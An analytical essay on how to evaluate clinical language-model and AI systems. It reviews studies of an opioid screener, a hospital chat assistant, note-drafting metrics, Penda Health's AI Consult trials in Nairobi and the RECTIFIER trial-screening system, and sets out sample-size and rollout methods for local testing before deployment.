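Afshar and colleagues conclude that the screener was "non-inferior" to doctors asking for consultations on their own initiative, meaning that the consultation rate hadn't fallen by more than half a percentage point. But doctors could still ask for consultations on their own while the screener was in use, and only 34 of the 267 consultations in the second period came through the alert. Without those 34, the rate would have been about 1.32%, still well within half a point of the first period's 1.35%, so an alert that prompted no consultations would probably have passed this test too.

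The causal claim is weakest for the drop in readmissions, although that result looks more impressive. At the earlier rate, the 267 patients would have had about 37 readmissions, but they had 21, 16 fewer. The 34 patients who came through the alert would have had only about five readmissions at the earlier rate, so even preventing all five would explain less than a third of the drop. The alert may have had a wider effect, for example if doctors dismissed it and later ordered the consultation by the usual route. But the share of consulted patients with alcohol misuse also fell, from 32.0% to 22.5%, and the earlier period partly overlapped with the Covid-19 pandemic. The analysis adjusted for an overall illness score and several other factors, but it could not account for every difference between the two periods.

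The University of Wisconsin School of Medicine and Public Health's news release, *AI screening tool helps refer patients for opioid use disorder treatment*, claims more than the study does. It describes the 47% lower odds of readmission as a comparison between patients identified by the screener and patients referred by their doctors. The preprint compares everyone who had a consultation after the launch with everyone who had one before, and most of the "after" group didn't come through the alert. The estimated cost of $6,801 per readmission avoided has the same problem, because it is based on attributing the whole drop to the screener.

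The screener also triggered surprisingly few alerts, in 157 of the 17,700 stays in the second period. The team expected about 3% of inpatients to have opioid use disorder, or roughly 530 of those stays. With a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 92%, the screener should have flagged about 490 of the 530 and another 1,370 by mistake. Perhaps the alert had extra conditions, or the earlier validation used a different threshold or mix of patients. Afshar and colleagues report no sensitivity or precision for the live period, so it's hard to know.

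The alert appeared 4,328 times, because it came back each time someone opened the patient's chart, and staff dismissed it about nine times in ten without giving a reason. Before the hospital-wide launch, all six people who answered a survey had said that the alert was helpful and didn't disrupt their work. This should worry anyone planning a few-shot version, because a system built from five examples would face the same busy staff, and its developers would know much less about how often it was right.

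### What usage logs can show

Doctors opened the next system when they wanted it, so there were no alerts to dismiss. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes a chat assistant built into the record system of a Belgian university hospital. It uses Qwen3-235B, an open model that runs on the hospital's server. The software gives the model the patient's documents and the doctor's question. The paper describes no labelled examples in the prompt, so this is a zero-shot system.

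The hospital first ran a one-month pilot with 28 physicians. Eighteen used the assistant daily and five gave up after trying it. The hospital then opened it to all doctors, nurses and students. In total, 1,028 people started 14,910 conversations between May and October 2025. Over a third of these were requests for specific information, and about a quarter were requests for summaries.

Usage logs are good evidence that people found the assistant convenient, but weaker evidence of how many people rely on it. Griot and colleagues count 561 users (54.6%) as active because they used the assistant at least once a week after their first conversation. Someone who first tried it in the final week would apparently qualify with a single conversation. The pilot physicians were also volunteers, and people who dislike a tool tend to stop using it, so they no longer appear in the logs.

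None of this measures accuracy, and the ratings are only a weak measure of it. During the pilot, physicians rated 47 of 815 answers (5.8%), 25 positively and 22 negatively. In routine use there were 190 ratings, covering fewer than 1% of answers, and 100 of them were negative. People may rate mostly the very good and very bad answers, so the share of negative ratings may not match the share of bad answers overall. The unrated answers can't be assumed to be fine either.

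The comments show that ratings were only loosely related to accuracy. One physician gave a thumbs-up to an answer but pointed out that it wrongly described an eye operation, placing both procedures on the same muscle when the surgeon had operated on two. Another praised an answer as accurate but noted that its advice on osteoporosis didn't suit a patient taking tamoxifen. The only "hallucination" that anyone reported was a statement that the team was considering palliative care. This wasn't in the notes, but the physician confirmed that it was true.

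### Drafts that nobody edits

If clinicians won't rate answers, a hospital could look at what they do with them. Kang and Zhang (2026) propose this in *KnowBench*. They work for Knowtex, which sells software that drafts notes from patient visits. Their measure, Effort Reduction, is the share of a draft that survives into the signed note:

Effort Reduction = words of the draft kept / words in the draft

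Across more than one million signed visits in 13 specialties, the figure was 97.99%. Knowtex fine-tunes its models and feeds clinicians' corrections back into training, so its system learns from far more than five examples.

The premise is that a clinician who signs a draft has reviewed it and accepted what it says. But people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it properly, which researchers call automation bias. A busy doctor can sign a draft without reading it, and the measure counts that as a success. Suppose a 500-word draft concerns a patient whose cancer has spread to the liver:

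| What happens | Effort Reduction | Is the signed note right? |
|---|---|---|
| The draft is right, and the doctor reads and signs it | 100% | Yes |
| The draft says "no liver metastases", and the doctor signs it unread | 100% | No |
| The draft says "no liver metastases", and the doctor deletes "no" | 99.8% | Yes |
| The draft doesn't mention the liver, and the doctor adds a sentence | 100% | Yes |

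The careful doctor who deletes "no" produces the lowest of the four scores. As the last row shows, Effort Reduction also misses omissions, even when doctors notice and fix them, because added text doesn't lower the score.

An average of 97.99% could mean that doctors change about ten words in every 500-word draft, or that they completely rewrite one draft in 50 and leave the other 49 alone. The distribution across visits would show which is happening, but Knowtex hasn't published it.

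Kang and Zhang are unusually open about the limits of their evidence. They write that text a doctor accepts isn't necessarily correct, and that readers can't tell whether doctors kept real clinical content or template text they never meant to edit. Some of the retained text also comes from the previous visit's note. The company has withheld the share of drafts that clinicians signed and the share of each final note that the system wrote. It also audits a sample of signed notes for factual errors but keeps the results internal, though they are the evidence a hospital would most want.

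The best suggestion is to measure review time alongside edits. If a doctor signs a 500-word note four seconds after opening it, the doctor hasn't read it. A longer time is weaker evidence that the doctor did read it, because the doctor may have been on the phone. A more direct check is to have someone else compare a random sample of signed notes with recordings of the visits, without knowing which parts the software wrote.

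### Why omissions go unreported

In the Belgian pilot, 6 of the 16 negative ratings that gave a reason cited omission, making it the most common reason. I suspect the true share was higher, because doctors can question a false statement they see on the screen, but they can notice an omission only if they already know the missing fact or go back to the record. Emergency physicians used the assistant heavily to prepare for patients they had often never met, and they are the least likely to know what is missing.

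Some omissions come from the software around the model, so changing the prompt would not fix them. The Belgian assistant reads at most 20 of the hospital's own documents per question, up to 50,000 characters in total. If a patient has hundreds of notes, the one that mentions liver metastases may never reach the model. One physician complained that the assistant didn't seem to have access to pathology results, and another reported that it couldn't access a patient's cancer history.

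Omissions are even harder to see with a screening list, because a missed patient isn't on it. Staff who work through the list find the false alarms, so the hospital gets a fair idea of precision without extra work. It learns nothing about recall unless somebody reads notes that the system didn't flag.

Estimating how many patients a system misses takes a lot of reading. System A, from the first section, found 80 patients and missed 20 among the 880 notes it didn't flag. If a doctor reads a random 100 of those 880, which takes over three hours at two minutes each, the sample will contain about two missed patients on average, with a 9% chance of containing none. Finding two would suggest that the system had missed about 18 patients, but the 95% interval runs from about 5 to 62, which puts recall between 56% and 94%. Reading the unflagged notes with the highest scores, or those that contain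 words like "mets", will find missed patients faster, but the doctor would then need to weight the results because those notes aren't typical.

### Detecting drift

Drift is a decline in a system's performance after launch, as the notes, the patients or the model change. Few hospitals have described in detail how they deal with it. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a scoping review from July 2026, found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in routine practice.

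To investigate a drop in performance, a hospital needs a record of what the system did at the time. For each note, I think it should log at least:

- the exact text the model received, including which documents the software retrieved and which it left out
- the versions of the model, the prompt and the examples, along with settings such as the decision threshold
- the output, with its score if there is one
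- who saw the output, when, and what they did next
- any label that a clinician later gives the note

The number of flags is the easiest warning sign to monitor, but it can stay the same while the system gets worse. Suppose System A still flags 120 notes a month, but only 60 are now correct instead of 80. If 100 patients a month still have advanced cancer, recall has fallen from 80% to 60% and precision from 67% to 50%. Detecting this decline would require new labels, because the number of flags has not changed.

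Running the system every month on a fixed set of labelled notes also helps identify why performance has dropped. If the score on the old notes drops, something in the system has changed, such as the model version. If that score holds steady while the score on new notes drops, the notes, the patients or the labelling have changed. Hospitals that use a vendor's model over the internet particularly need the fixed set because the vendor could update the model without much warning.

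The Belgian hospital tracks model versions and tests each new one on MedQA and on its own tasks, then has a group of experienced physicians try it before releasing it to everyone. The hospital's own tasks and the physician trial seem much more useful than MedQA, because exam scores poorly predict how well a model extracts facts from notes. For monitoring after launch, Griot and colleagues suggest reading a systematic sample of conversations, using a second model to look for unsafe answers, and logging indirect signals such as how soon the user asks another question. A second model could have the same weaknesses as the first, so I would rely mainly on the sampled conversations.

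Once staff act on the output, the system also starts to change the notes it will later read. If the team writes "known to palliative care" about a patient it flagged, the system will find that patient easily next time, and its measured recall will rise even if it is no better at finding new patients. This is another reason to count separately the patients nobody had yet referred. Alerts that lead to treatment can instead make the system look worse than it is. If an early warning leads to antibiotics that prevent sepsis, the log will record a false alarm.

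## Randomised trials

A log can't show whether an alert was a false alarm or prevented an illness, because nobody knows what would have happened without the alert. A randomised trial assigns the system by chance, so the two groups differ only by chance and by the system. If their outcomes differ by more than chance would explain, the system caused the difference. Afshar and colleagues' before-and-after study of the opioid screener had no randomised comparison.

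A randomised trial measures the effect of giving staff the system. Researchers normally count every patient in the group they were randomly assigned to, even if the doctor ignored every alert (an intention-to-treat analysis). An accurate system that nobody uses will therefore show no effect, which is the right answer for a hospital deciding whether to buy it. In *Benchmark bickering*, Kucharski passes on advice from Megan Stevenson, who studies algorithms in the justice system, to compare a human plus a machine with a human alone.

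An accurate system can have little effect on patient outcomes. System A finds 80 of every 100 patients with advanced cancer. Suppose the palliative care team already knows 60 of the 100, and the system finds 32 of the other 40. If nurses follow up three-quarters of those 32 and half of the patients they contact accept palliative care, 12 more patients receive it. At the same follow-up rate, a system that found all 40 would raise that number to 15. If nurses instead followed up all 32 patients found by System A, it would rise to 16.

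### Three studies in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who train for three years and then do a supervised internship, see most of the patients. Since 2024 they have had a tool called AI Consult, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check their notes.

In the first version, a clinician had to press a button to get advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 consultations in which a clinician had requested advice. The advice matched local guidelines in 99% of them, and 3.4% of the responses contained invented or inaccurate content. One response expanded "FGC", short for "fair general condition", to "female genital circumcision". In 62% of the consultations, however, the clinician changed nothing after receiving the advice.

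Some responses matched the guidelines but were still harmful. The physicians judged 115 responses actively harmful, but only 14 of the 1,469 failed to match the guidelines, so at least 101 of the harmful responses matched them.

The harmful advice ended up in the final notes in 58% of cases, and the helpful advice in only 22%. Some of this gap may come from how adoption was counted, rather than from clinicians preferring bad advice. When the researchers re-examined the most serious cases, most were omissions, such as the tool endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician who then did nothing was counted as adopting harmful advice, whereas adopting helpful advice takes work.

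Penda rebuilt the tool in January 2025. The new version runs whenever a clinician finishes a part of the notes and shows a green tick, a yellow bell or a red pop-up that the clinician has to acknowledge. It is a few-shot system because its prompt contains examples of green, yellow and red responses for each part of the visit. Penda used the examples largely to set thresholds, such as making missing vital signs a red alert. Penda also had to loosen the rules for incomplete patient histories, which were setting off too many alerts.

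Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied the new version after Penda gave it to a random half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The abstract counts 39,849 visits, although the two groups add up to 39,579. Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. The error rates below follow from the published reductions and the number of visits needed to avoid one error:

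| Kind of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Ordering tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

These reductions are worthwhile, but the physicians rated the notes, not the care itself. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes (a median of about 600 characters against 490 by the end), so some of the other clinicians' apparent errors may be steps they took but didn't write down. The raters also agreed poorly on what counted as an error, with kappas of 0.22 to 0.29. When GPT-4.1 rated the visits instead, the reduction in treatment errors was larger, at 22%. Korom and colleagues suggest this may be because the clinicians had been writing for a similar model. OpenAI funded the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis.

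The study also shows that the tool's benefit depends heavily on getting staff to respond to its alerts. The tool ran silently for the comparison group, so Penda could count the alerts those clinicians would have seen. At first, clinicians with the tool left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about as often as colleagues who couldn't see the alerts. Penda then coached the clinicians who had the tool and showed them how they compared with their peers, and the figure fell to 20%. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month and 13% afterwards.

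In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the tool group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better. That difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered.

### The trial of treatment failure

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of patient outcomes, run between April and July 2025. The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics rather than individual patients, because a clinician can't have the tool for one patient and not for the next. They counted a treatment as failed if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Physicians who didn't know which officers had the tool decided which cases counted as failures.

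| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical officers | 52 | 51 |
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failure | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Death or hospital admission | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |
| Lost to follow-up | 61 | 29 |

The main result is an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). A ratio below 1 favours the tool, so the adjusted estimate points towards a benefit even though the tool group had slightly more failures. Adjustment can reverse the direction of a result when the groups are unevenly spread across clinics, as they were here. At the Kawangware clinic, 329 of the analysed patients saw a clinician with the tool and 24 saw one without. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585.

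An invented example with two clinics shows how this works:

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) |

The tool does better at each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients come from the clinic where failures are common. Adjusting for clinic and clinician therefore gives a more trustworthy comparison than the raw one. But there were only 196 failures, fewer than two per clinician, so the adjusted estimate depends heavily on the statistical model. The estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker support than it sounds because this kind of model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average.

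In absolute terms, the adjusted result is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 13 fewer to one more. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), an NPR story, reports "a 23% decrease in treatment failures" that was not statistically significant. That percentage comes from the adjusted odds ratio, and readers would be unlikely to infer from it that the tool group had eight more failures.

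Ratings of the notes improved, as they had in the earlier study. In a sample of 2,000 consultations, the odds of a better rating with the model were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan. But the researchers found no clear improvement in the specific decisions they tracked, such as prescribing antibiotics correctly for fever, diagnosing high blood pressure or referring malnourished children. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, while running the model cost four cents, but the researchers chose that analysis after the trial.

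Independent reviewers attributed none of the 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, to the tool. Physicians who reviewed 1,000 red alerts rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%.

### Why better notes didn't clearly help patients

Perhaps few of the failures were preventable. Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports during Korom and colleagues' study, and reviewers thought that in six of them an alert might have prevented or reduced the harm if someone had seen it and acted. If half of all treatment failures were like that and clinicians heeded every alert, the tool would halve the failure rate. Agweyu and colleagues designed their trial to detect a fall of that size, from 2% to 1%, which is close to the best case.

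Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of the 1,000 reviewed red alerts, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The physicians thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28% of cases. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, whereas Penda had needed weeks of coaching to get clinicians to respond in the earlier study. Ignored advice must have weakened the effect, but it can't be the full explanation, since clinicians followed enough of the advice to improve the notes.

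The comparison group may also have learned from the tool. The trial started enrolling patients in the same network four days after the earlier rollout ended. Unless clinicians stayed in the same groups as in the rollout, many in the comparison group had just used the tool for eleven weeks. Korom and colleagues found that clinicians with the tool had begun to avoid mistakes before any alert appeared. If the habit lasted, the trial would underestimate the tool's effect on clinicians who have never used it.

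The outcome is probably insensitive too. Physicians found treatment errors in about half of all visits, but only around 4% of patients said they weren't feeling better, so patients can't have noticed any effect from most of these errors within days. Patients' behaviour can even make worse care look better. In Korom and colleagues' study, 7.9% of patients who got inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who got only appropriate ones, presumably because people like to leave with a prescription.

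One clinician told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy with what looked like a cold. A yellow alert about his heart rate led her to listen to his chest, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Without the alert he would have gone home, and the trial would have counted him as a success unless somebody had found the defect within 14 days.

Still, an algorithm can improve outcomes of this kind. *A novel electronic algorithm using host biomarker point-of-care tests* reports a trial of about 3,200 children with fever in Tanzania. Clinical failure by day 7 was 2.3% with the new algorithm and 4.1% with an older one. The new algorithm used extra bedside tests, though, while AI Consult can only review what the clinician has typed. *A digital health algorithm to guide antibiotic prescription in pediatric outpatient care* reports a later trial of about 28,800 children, in which clinical failure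 was 3.7% with the algorithm and 3.8% with usual care. That algorithm was meant to guide antibiotic use without making children worse, so similar failure rates were a good result.

The simplest explanation is that the trial was too small. If the tool cuts treatment failures by 13%, the same as the reduction in treatment errors, the trial had about a 12% chance of a statistically significant result. This calculation counts every 90 patients as 60, as the researchers did, because patients of the same clinician tend to resemble each other. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people, which is roughly the number the same calculation gives for detecting a 12.5% cut.

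Lack of power alone is enough to explain the result, although the other reasons probably made the true effect smaller. The trial is good evidence that the tool doesn't halve treatment failures, because a halving lies just outside the interval. It doesn't establish whether the tool does nothing for patients or prevents one failure in eight, and preventing one in eight would be well worth four cents a patient.

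### Screening patients for a heart failure trial

A trial at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, had a much clearer result. The group was recruiting patients for a study of heart failure treatment, and staff had to read each patient's notes to see who qualified. Unlu and colleagues built a system called RECTIFIER to do the first reading. It retrieves relevant passages from the record and uses GPT-4 to answer a question about each eligibility criterion.

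On old records, RECTIFIER was 97.9% to 100% accurate across 13 criteria, compared with 91.7% to 100% for study staff, according to *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials*. Their accuracy differed most on whether the patient had symptomatic heart failure. *AI Screens Patients for Clinical Trials With Greater Accuracy Than Staff* reports that the team used notes from 100 patients for development, 282 for validation and 1,894 for the final test, so RECTIFIER was built and tested on far more than five examples.

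The randomised trial, published in *JAMA* in 2025, assigned 4,476 patients to screening by RECTIFIER or by staff alone. According to Mass General Brigham's *AI Screening for Heart Failure Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment, Study Finds*, staff briefly checked every chart that RECTIFIER marked as eligible. The people who then phoned the patients didn't know which method had identified each patient.

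| | RECTIFIER, then staff | Staff alone |
|---|---|---|
| Found eligible | 458 (20.4%) | 284 (12.7%) |
| Enrolled | 35 (1.6%) | 19 (0.9%) |
| Enrolled, as a share of those eligible | 7.6% | 6.7% |

HealthDay's *AI-Assisted Screening Tool Speeds Trial Eligibility Determination* (2025) gives hazard ratios of 1.78 for eligibility and 1.79 for enrolment, so both happened at nearly 1.8 times the rate with the tool. The evidence for the eligibility gain is strong. The enrolment estimate is less certain because it is based on 54 people, with a rough 95% interval of 1.05 to 3.2.

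The 60% rise in eligible patients must come mostly from speed, since a few points of accuracy can't explain it. Both groups had the same fixed period, and staff reading charts by hand got through fewer in that time. The extra patients enrolled at about the same rate as the others, which suggests that RECTIFIER wasn't adding people who didn't qualify. Enrolment benefits research before it benefits any patient. Three of the trial's authors hold equity in a company called AIwithCare.

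Even on this kind of task, a language model doesn't always save time. Oncology News' *Human–AI collaboration improves accuracy of oncology clinical trial pre-screening* describes a randomised evaluation by Parikh and colleagues (2026) using old records of cancer patients. Accuracy rose by about five points when a language model helped staff, but reviewing a chart took as long as before. Staff still went through every chart, whereas those using RECTIFIER didn't have to review the charts it had rejected.

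RECTIFIER's accuracy probably carried over because its task is narrow and easy to check. A staff member can confirm from the chart in minutes that a patient has heart failure and takes a certain drug, but nobody can confirm so quickly that a feverish child needs a different treatment. There are also fewer steps between the output and the outcome: someone checks the chart, phones the patient and gets an answer. The outcome was also common, with 742 eligible patients to compare in RECTIFIER's trial, against 196 treatment failures at Penda in a trial twice the size.

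Finding patients with advanced cancer is closer to RECTIFIER's task than to AI Consult's. A nurse can check a flag against the patient's note, and a trial could count new palliative care consultations within weeks. It would be harder to show whether those patients then suffer less, because more steps separate the flag from that outcome. Missing a patient also matters more here than in recruitment, where the study loses only one possible participant.

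### The same models with untrained users

In an Oxford-led trial published in *Nature Medicine*, Bean and colleagues (2026) tested 1,298 members of the public who, unlike RECTIFIER's users, did not know what to look for. Participants read medical scenarios and were asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Three language models, working alone, named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a comparison group who used whatever they normally would at home.

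The scenarios were invented and the models are old, so the gap may be a different size today. Testing the models alone would not have revealed it, because a model given the whole scenario gets every relevant fact, including those a person typing questions might not mention. Clinical notes can also leave out relevant facts, and AI Consult can't comment on a symptom the clinician never wrote down.

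### What trials can't do

Most trials of medical AI are much smaller than the ones above. *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care* found 19 completed trials, eight of them with language models, with a median of 335 participants. At a failure rate of 2%, a trial of that size would have about seven failures in total. Eleven of the 19 reported a positive main result, so their main outcomes must mostly have been more common or easier to change.

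A trial also tests one use in one place. Penda's clinics are urban and private, with good digital records and regular audits, and the prompt describes local guidelines and diseases. RECTIFIER's developers say they can change its questions to recruit for cancer or diabetes trials. That may well work, but each new set of questions is a new task, and the 97.9% accuracy was measured on the original set. A hospital that uses 30 prompts isn't going to run a trial for each one.

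New models come out faster than trials can be completed. Penda's trial enrolled its last patient in July 2025, and the paper came out in June 2026. OpenAI had released stronger models than GPT-4o before enrolment ended. Agweyu and colleagues accept that their result applies to one point in time. The findings about people should stay relevant for longer, because a clinician who sees six patients an hour won't have more time to read the alerts from a better model.

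The trial's abstract calls the tool "safe", but the discussion warns that the trial was too small to detect rare severe events. When a study finds no cases of a harm in *n* patients, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the harm's true rate is about 3/*n*. The tool group had 4,693 patients and no harm attributed to the tool, so the upper end is about one patient in 1,560, even assuming that the reviewers would have recognised every case. Penda's clinics handle 400,000 visits a year, so the trial is compatible with the tool seriously harming as many as 256 patients annually.

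## Evidence to require before deployment

A hospital can't run a randomised trial for every prompt, so it has to decide what weaker evidence is enough for each one. Researchers disagree about how much of that evidence can come from benchmarks.

### What a benchmark can justify

Zhang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) argue in their ICML position paper, *Benchmarks Cannot Establish Deployment Readiness of Clinical AI*, that benchmarks should only be used to find promising models, never to justify deploying one. They point out that many models with top scores have failed at seemingly related clinical tasks, while others with modest scores have brought clinical benefits. They want more prospective studies and policies that reward clinical evaluation.

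According to one version of the paper's abstract, benchmarks "often tell us very little about deployment readiness"; according to another, they "fundamentally cannot establish" it. The second claim sounds stronger but is easier to defend, because no test on stored text includes the nurse who has to act on the output. How informative a score is to a hospital depends on the benchmark and the task. In Kim and Yoon's data, exam scores predicted results on other exams much better than they predicted performance at information extraction.

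Wu and colleagues argued for benchmarks when they introduced BRIDGE in 2025. They accept that the riskiest uses need clinical trials, but object that trials are slow, expensive and unable to cover every use. They are right about these limits, but the limits don't show that a benchmark can replace a trial. A hospital can also test a system on its own notes and then run it silently, without using its output in care, which costs far less than a trial.

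In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025), Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues argue that researchers can and should test whether a benchmark measures the real task it is meant to represent. Gu and colleagues add that the benchmark should match the intended use, and that developers should report separate scores for different abilities instead of one average.

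In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) blame unstated assumptions for the gap between tests and practice. Task assumptions concern the text a model receives, such as who wrote the question, while outcome assumptions concern what people do with the answer. A better benchmark can fix task assumptions, but checking outcome assumptions requires studying people.

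They illustrate this with Bean and colleagues' trial, in which members of the public used language models to work out what might be wrong with a patient:

| What was tested | Success rate | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|
| The model, with a complete description written by doctors | 95% | |
| The model, with a single question written by a user | 83% | 12 |
| The model, in a conversation with a user | 64% | 19 |
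| The user's own final answer | 34% | 30 |

Raman and colleagues attribute the first 31 points of the gap to task assumptions and the last 30 to outcome assumptions, so in this case a more realistic benchmark could have revealed about half the gap. The other half is what remained after the first two steps, so it could include other causes. It also comes from one trial with untrained users, and a palliative care nurse might lose much less of the benefit.

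In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) describe 28 deployment cases from medicine and other fields and conclude that benchmark success is often a weak guide to usefulness. In one case, Epic's sepsis model missed 67% of sepsis cases and raised alerts for 18% of patients. Such examples show that a system can perform poorly in use despite good test results, but not how often this happens, because the 28 cases aren't a random sample of deployments.

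### The cost of waiting

Withholding a useful tool also harms patients. In the example from the last section, System A led to 12 more patients receiving palliative care for every 100 with advanced cancer. If a hospital has 100 such patients a month, a year's delay means 144 patients miss out on palliative care. Even if there is a 30% chance that the system would do no good, the expected number who miss out is about 100.

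That is a strong argument against requiring a long trial for every system, but a much weaker one against shorter tests. By the same calculation, the delay from a six-week silent trial would harm about 13 patients, but the trial could reveal a broken data feed or an unmanageable number of false alarms.

Raman and colleagues answer the objection about cost by saying that checking task assumptions takes only a few samples from the place where the system will be used. "A few" is optimistic, because researchers would need about 100 cases of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 95% to 83%. Most hospitals could still afford this.

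A test is worth the delay only if a bad result would change the decision. So before each step, the hospital should write down what result would make it stop.

### A written use and a frozen system

The first requirement is a statement of use. For the palliative care team it might be:

"At 7 a.m. each weekday, the system scans the notes of adult inpatients and lists the patients with advanced cancer who have no palliative care referral. A nurse reads the passage that put each patient on the list and decides whether to call the ward. Doctors refer patients as before."

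The intended use determines much of how the system should be tested. The test has to use notes as they stood at 7 a.m., and patients with a referral don't count as successes. Yang and colleagues also recommend specifying the use first, then examining how the inputs and outcomes arise, and then testing under matching conditions.

The statement should also set limits, such as a sensitivity of at least 0.85 and at most 15 flags a day. If nobody can say who will act on a flag, or what happens to the patients the system misses, the project should stop here.

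Next, the hospital freezes the model version, the instruction, the examples and their order, the temperature, any threshold, and the software that fetches the notes. A test result applies only to the version tested, so if a vendor won't keep a version available or announce changes, the hospital should look for another vendor.

A hospital can't assume that settings from another hospital will work. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) warns against transferring score thresholds, prompt wording or temperatures between institutions without local calibration.

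The team must not test the prompt on notes it used to choose the examples and wording. If it rewords the prompt after seeing the results, it needs new test notes.

### How many notes to read

The local test should use consecutive notes, meaning every eligible note from a set period. A keyword search would leave out patients whose doctors used unusual words, who are the patients the system is most likely to miss.

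The number of positive cases needed to estimate a sensitivity *p* to within a margin *d*, with 95% confidence, is roughly

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Estimating a sensitivity near 0.90 to within 0.05, with 95% confidence, requires 139 positive notes (3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, rounded up). If 2% of notes are positive, the team has to read about 6,950 unselected notes to find them.

However, 139 cases may be too few to test the system against a pass mark. Suppose the hospital requires 95% confidence that sensitivity is at least 0.85. It could check this with the lower end of a one-sided Wilson interval, the kind of bound that *Evidence sufficiency assessment* uses to decide which of an AI agent's answers can skip clinician review. The system would then have to find at least 126 of the 139 cases. A system with a true sensitivity of 0.90 would find 125 on average, so it would fail about half the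 time. The hospital would need about 282 cases to give that system an 80% chance of passing.

| Positive cases | Notes to read at 10% prevalence | Notes to read at 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 139 | 1,390 (46 hours) | 6,950 (232 hours) |
| 282 | 2,820 (94 hours) | 14,100 (470 hours) |

The hours assume two minutes a note and one reader. If several notes come from the same patient, the team needs more.

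A doctor can write five examples for few-shot learning in a few minutes, but finding out whether they work for a rare condition can take one person six weeks. Testing also requires labeled cases, and few-shot learning was attractive because those are scarce.

A team can reduce the work by estimating precision first, which requires reviewing only the flagged notes. This takes a day or two, and the team can stop there if precision is far too low. A cancer registry could also supply a list of known patients, which would make positive cases much easier to find. But registry patients tend to have a clear diagnosis on file, so the system would probably perform better on them than on the patients the team wants to find.

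The hospital should define serious errors in advance, such as confusing two patients' records, and count them separately. If the team finds no serious errors in 300 cases, the true rate could still be about 1%, by the 3/*n* rule from the last section. At that rate, a system that handles 20,000 cases a year would make 200 serious errors a year. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 takes 3,000 cases without a serious error.

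### Results by patient group

A system can perform well on average and still work badly for some groups of patients. The obvious groups to check are those defined by age, sex, ethnicity and language, but differences in the notes matter too. A system might do well on oncologists' notes and badly on surgeons', or fail for new patients who have only one short note.

If the 139 positive cases split evenly into four groups, each has about 35, which is too few to estimate sensitivity precisely. A system that finds 31 of 35 has a 95% interval of 0.74 to 0.95, which is compatible with missing anywhere from 5% to 26% of the group's positive cases. Getting 139 positive cases in each group would take 27,800 notes at 2% prevalence.

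A local test can detect only large differences between groups. With 35 cases, the system would have to miss ten before the whole interval fell below 0.85. The hospital should stop if that happens. Otherwise, it should read every missed case for a common cause and keep collecting results by group after launch. If a group has only five or six cases, the test can't show how well the system works for that group, and staff should keep finding those patients the way they did before the system.

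### From silent trial to launch

A silent trial repeats the local test on live notes. At 250 notes a day and 2% prevalence, collecting 139 positive cases would take about four weeks. The hospital should stop if sensitivity falls below the limit in the statement of use, the software often fails to fetch the right notes, or it produces more flags than the nurses could read.

The team also needs a rule for what to do if the hidden output shows that a patient is in danger. Someone has to tell the ward, even though the output will then affect that patient's care, which a silent trial is meant to avoid.

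Most hospitals would then introduce the system a few wards at a time. If 12 wards start in groups of three, a month apart, the hospital can draw lots for the order. This design, called a stepped-wedge trial, costs little more than an ordinary rollout. Each month, the hospital compares new palliative care consultations on wards that have the system with those on wards still waiting. No ward waits more than a few months, which largely addresses the objection that the trial withholds a useful tool.

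The evaluation should include a comparison with what doctors do without the system. The hospital should pause the rollout if doctors refer fewer patients because they assume those patients will appear on the system's list, or if nurses leave many flags unread.

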